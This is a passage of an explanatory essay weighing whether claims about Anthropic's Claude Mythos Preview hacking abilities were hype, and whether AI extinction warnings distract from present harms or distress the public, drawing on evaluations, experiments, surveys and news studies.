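On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking for general release. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model, including up to $100 million in free use, so that they could secure their software.

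This case suits the accusation of advertising almost perfectly, because the announcement made the product sound extraordinarily powerful and the restriction stopped most people from checking. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an expert who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and that Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The expert wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Marcus added that AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm. Some people who worry about AI had doubts too. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin answered a complaint that his own explainer had been too alarmist by saying he was "50/50".

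The UK government's AI Security Institute was one of the few outsiders able to test Claude Mythos Preview early. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

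In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic had praised together. One is finding a flaw in software, and the other is exploiting it, which means working out how to use it to crash a program or take control of it.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks of how well models exploit flaws into one score. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models. Epoch AI found that they were looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos, or at benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

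Mythos's ability to find flaws was harder to judge. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos may not account for the whole rise, because the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already run other AI tools on it. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

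Anthropic was therefore right to claim a "leap" in exploiting flaws, but a leap in finding them was unproven. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". Some of the evidence came from interested parties. One of the benchmarks that raised the score most was Anthropic's own, and several of the companies that praised Mythos were Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. But the government's tests and other benchmarks supported the same conclusion.

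The expert Marcus quoted was right to be suspicious in April, when there was little evidence beyond the company's word. By June the suspicion mattered much less, because people could argue about curl and the 32-step attack instead. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the publicity in both months. Its accuracy about hacking is only weak evidence for its warnings about extinction, which nobody can test in the same way.

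### What the critics stand to gain

Critics have interests too. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which Alexander values at $3 billion. The company benefits when investors believe that today's language models are a dead end, so we shouldn't take LeCun's word for this, by his own rule about people who sell products. But he was already saying in January 2022, long before he had AMI Labs to promote, that a program trained only on text would never understand a table. If Amodei's early worries show that he didn't invent them to sell Claude, we should draw the same conclusion about LeCun from his early doubts.

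Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a presidential adviser, and investors in start-ups have good reason to dislike expensive approval processes. He also helped make the administration's AI policy, so a public panic about AI reflects on his own work. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies too. These interests don't make Sacks wrong that a slowdown could turn into a cartel. Anyone can check that claim by reading what Amodei's proposals would allow.

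In *Three Points on AI Safety*, Decker (2026) writes that AI is "nowhere close to killing us all" and that it has no realistic way to do so for at least three years. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs with AI, sponsored the post. Decker discloses this in the opening lines and promises that his views are independent. The disclosure is helpful because readers then know to rely on his reasons rather than his assurance, but they can't learn from it whether Mechanize would have paid for the opposite opinion.

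Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the claim that money explains the fear of AI, because they want AI left unregulated. He admits that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI. If he is right, people have paid to spread both the warnings and the claim that money explains the fear.

The critics also pass the test that Alexander set for people who worry about AI, which was whether anyone agrees with them without being paid to. Pinker, Bender and Narayanan are academics and don't run AI companies. The sums are also sometimes small. Bender and Hanna earn something from their book calling AI a con, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares earn something from their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but a stake in Anthropic or AMI Labs is probably worth far more than either book earns.

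## Do the warnings distract from present harms or hurt those who hear them?

A warning can be sincere, and even correct, and still do harm. Some critics say talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Others say it makes people anxious or depressed, especially the young. Researchers can test both claims without waiting to see whether the warnings come true.

### What extinction talk might push aside

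In March 2023, three days after an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause, four of the people behind the phrase "stochastic parrots" replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media so that people can recognise it, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies exploit workers and take other people's data, synthetic media spread, and a few people gather power. They wanted the people affected to have a say, including immigrants who face "digital border walls" and workers traumatised by filtering AI output. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters'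 *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Hanna and Bender later added wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their staff to the list of present harms. In their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they accused corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

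The argument that the warnings distract from present harms assumes that attention is limited, as it is in a parliament or on a front page. It also assumes that warnings about extinction take attention from AI's other harms rather than from something else. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction might drop one about biased hiring software, but it might equally drop one about football.

A famous warning could also increase attention to AI in general. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI's harms, all of them about present harms. After the warning they publish 300, including 30 about extinction. The share about present harms falls from 100% to 90%, but the number rises from 100 to 270. Whether the warning distracted from present harms depends on how many of those 270 articles would have appeared without it, which nobody can observe directly.

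AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the effects of automated systems, has a milder complaint. It takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models already need governing. This claim is harder to test because it depends on how much attention superintelligence deserves.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best test of the distraction argument so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

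The researchers randomly divided the participants into groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were based on real ones, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

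Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first experiment they said how likely AI was to cause each one or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how probable a harm was with how serious it would be, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third repeated all these questions. These are the main effects of reading the extinction headlines:

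| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

In both the first and third experiments, headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first, people who read them also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. In the third, the effect on immediate harm was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

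The fall of 0.42 points is the one result that clearly favours the critics. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if none of the effects were real, about three or four of those tests would be expected to look significant at the usual 5% level. After a correction for this, the fall narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third experiment found a slight rise. Judging from its p-value, the third experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction is therefore unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

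Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. Reading a few alarming headlines evidently didn't make them forget about misinformation or lost jobs.

However, the participants could rate every harm as equally serious, whereas editors and foundations have to choose how to divide limited space and money. The participants also answered just after reading five short texts, and hearing about extinction for three years could have a different effect. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks "is not automatically" at the expense of present ones, which is a more cautious claim than the article's title. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open how the warnings affect funding,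 expertise and regulation.

### Newspapers, money and laws

Existential risk is a small part of news coverage of AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to sort the 16,312 articles that reported some harm into one or more categories. About half covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal matters and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.2%.

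These figures are rough. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and the model plainly misclassified about 15% of a test sample. But even if the true share were double, extinction would still be a minor subject. Critics could point out that environmental harm appeared in only 1.9% of the articles, about a quarter as many as extinction. The ratio is striking for people living beside a data centre, but it doesn't show that stories about extinction displaced coverage of environmental harm.

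If coverage of extinction crowded out other harms, you would expect outlets that write more about it to write less about the rest. Right-leaning outlets show a hint of this. They mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles and environmental harm in 0.7%, compared with 6.8% and 2.4% for left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that right-leaning American outlets also wrote less about social and economic harms. But those outlets wrote much more than others about discrimination, often complaining that AI was biased against conservatives. The outlets' politics explain these differences at least as well as distraction does.

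News about AI products also competes for space with coverage of present harms. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of the British media in which nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. If journalists have too little time for wrongful arrests, product launches may be more to blame than stories about extinction. But a count of articles can understate how vivid the fear is. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three newspapers studied commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts.

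American states have passed many laws about present harms during the argument about extinction. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 144 new state laws on AI that year, up from 99 in 2024. It also counted 67 new laws restricting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people. The laws that California and New York passed on the most advanced models were among the year's most prominent, so extinction may get a bigger share of the publicity than of the legislation.

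States had enacted another 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, slightly fewer than by the same date a year earlier, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). They did so despite efforts by the Trump administration and members of Congress to limit such laws. Those efforts seem a more direct threat to rules about biased software than anything MIRI has written. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) describes separate bills on AI in health care, mental health and employment, which suggests that legislators are not thinking only about superintelligence.

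The number of laws is a poor measure of their strength, since one demanding law can do more than dozens of narrow ones. Most states had also finished legislating for the year before Coxon resigned in September, so the 2027 sessions will be a better test of what happens after 150 million views.

### Does each step of the argument hold?

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in premises, drawing on Gebru, a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature and others. They list four supposed effects of talking about extinction:

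- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

According to the argument, talk of extinction distracts from real harms if it has these effects. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

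They accept that investment has soared, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. They also accept that executives have a lot of influence, but tobacco and energy executives used theirs to play down the dangers of their products. As for companies steering the discussion, a present harm that embarrasses a company can get its attention quickly. Google's chief executive, for example, publicly called his company's biased AI images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

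Their example of a politician is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. The example is out of date, because California passed a safety law for such models the following year. But the veto was never strong evidence about politicians in general, and the 67 deepfake laws of 2025 support the same conclusion better.

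Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might want developers to spend their time removing prejudice from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does nothing to prevent it. Researchers must face a similar trade-off, since someone who spends ten years studying how to control a superintelligence can't spend them studying wrongful arrests. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis by Grunewald which found that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving money in 2023. This is evidence that their funding hadn't collapsed, but the organisations might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

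One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter that Gebru and her colleagues criticized. Readers can check the paper's reasoning, but an author who sided with Gebru might have searched harder for cases of distraction.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the opposite view, that one worry tends to strengthen another. This is plausible where the same rule would help with both. Gebru and her colleagues want companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and people who fear extinction also want outsiders to know what the laboratories are building. It is less plausible where money or staff can go to only one project. The evidence so far gives little support to the claim that fear of extinction has drawn attention away from present harms, but it doesn't rule out that some groups working on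 those harms get less help than they otherwise would.

### Do the warnings make people depressed?

In May 2026 LeCun told Axios that a small proportion of high school students were "actually kind of depressed" because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. He said this had "a profound effect on their psychology", as quoted in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026).

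He didn't give a figure or a study. He is very probably right that such students exist, since in a country with millions of teenagers some will be depressed about almost anything in the news. It is much harder to know whether the warnings made them depressed. Suppose a school has 1,000 students, 100 of them depressed, and half of all the students have read that AI may end humanity. Even if reading this affects no one's mood, about 50 of the depressed students will have read it. Some of them may well mention AI when they explain how they feel.

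Angelo also cites a Gallup poll in which 31% of people aged 14 to 29 said they were anxious or angry about AI's development, up from 22% a year earlier. The rise is large, but the figure combines two emotions, and being angry about a technology isn't depression. Gallup's comparison also can't show what caused the rise. Young people heard more about extinction that year, but they also heard that AI would wipe out entry-level office jobs, and LeCun's own example mixes the two fears. Someone who wants to protect students from despair would need to know which warning was responsible.

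LeCun had made a similar complaint while he was at Meta, as had François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that a critic on X had shared messages from an online chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. One person described "months of grief", and another was having trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. LeCun commented that pessimists "just get depressed and give up". Chollet said he sometimes heard from people so sure that AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement.

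These messages are good evidence that fear of AI can make some people miserable, but they can't tell us how many, because a critic picked them from a group that people join when they are already worried. They also don't fit LeCun's second claim well. One member described six months of panic "to save my family", and even very unhappy people haven't given up if they are joining a campaign.

Chollet's example applies to optimism as well as fear. He had also heard from people who weren't saving because they expected AI to bring abundance within 10 to 20 years. If it is irresponsible to tell people that AI may kill them before they retire, so is telling them that AI will soon make everyone rich, as AI companies fairly often do.

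A survey that found more depression among people who fear AI would show only a correlation. The fear might cause the depression, but people who are already depressed may also find gloomy predictions more convincing. To test whether warnings cause depression, researchers could randomly assign people to read one and then track their mood for several weeks. Hoes and Gilardi assigned warnings at random but questioned each person only once. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, few American adults worried a lot about AI in daily life, but even a small share of the population is many people.

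If the warnings cause distress, that is a reason to give them carefully, and perhaps to keep the most lurid versions away from children. LeCun himself said nobody should dismiss a risk just because it causes fear, and that fear can help people concentrate on finding solutions.

### Do frightened people act or give up?

Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them. Their research, much of it about health, finds that these messages work better when they also show people something they can do about the danger. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung next to a helpline number can deal with the fear by quitting. People who see no obvious way to reduce the danger may try to reduce their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject.

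Extinction from AI is an awkward subject for such a message. Smokers can protect themselves by quitting, but a person who stops using AI doesn't prevent OpenAI from training a model. Only governments can arrange the worldwide halt that MIRI wants. An ordinary person can sign a petition or write to a politician, but may reasonably doubt that either will make much difference.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to do such things. They work for organisations that want stronger rules for AI, and they take the risk of extinction seriously. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages.

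Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced.

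Their experiment supports the ranking better than the explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably also reminded people of death, but they did better than messages about extinction. So avoiding thoughts of death can't fully explain the ranking, and the lack of a familiar example may matter more. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that raised public concern. They think it worked because people knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

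The method also compares messages only with one another, so the message in last place might still persuade people to act. Participants chose the words they found compelling, but nobody measured whether they took any action afterwards, such as writing letters. The result is a good reason for campaigners to talk about jobs, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction makes people give up.

A talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 gives some idea of how people respond to hearing the argument at length. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how attendees answered surveys before and after.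 About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

The survey adapted Grace's question about the chance of extinction, telling people to assume that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up just one, from 40–60% to the next. The average rose by only about six percentage points. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

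Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, after about an hour on a question that specialists have disagreed about for years.

The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some may also have given higher answers because the speaker they had just heard, who helped write the study, hoped they would. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so we can't tell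 how much of the change came from Soares's arguments.

After the event, the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. This doesn't look like resignation, although someone who has lost hope could still agree that governments should act. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether people felt hopeless or planned to do anything, and didn't contact them again. Asking the same people a month later whether they had written to a politician, and how well they were sleeping, would have tested LeCun's claim much more directly.
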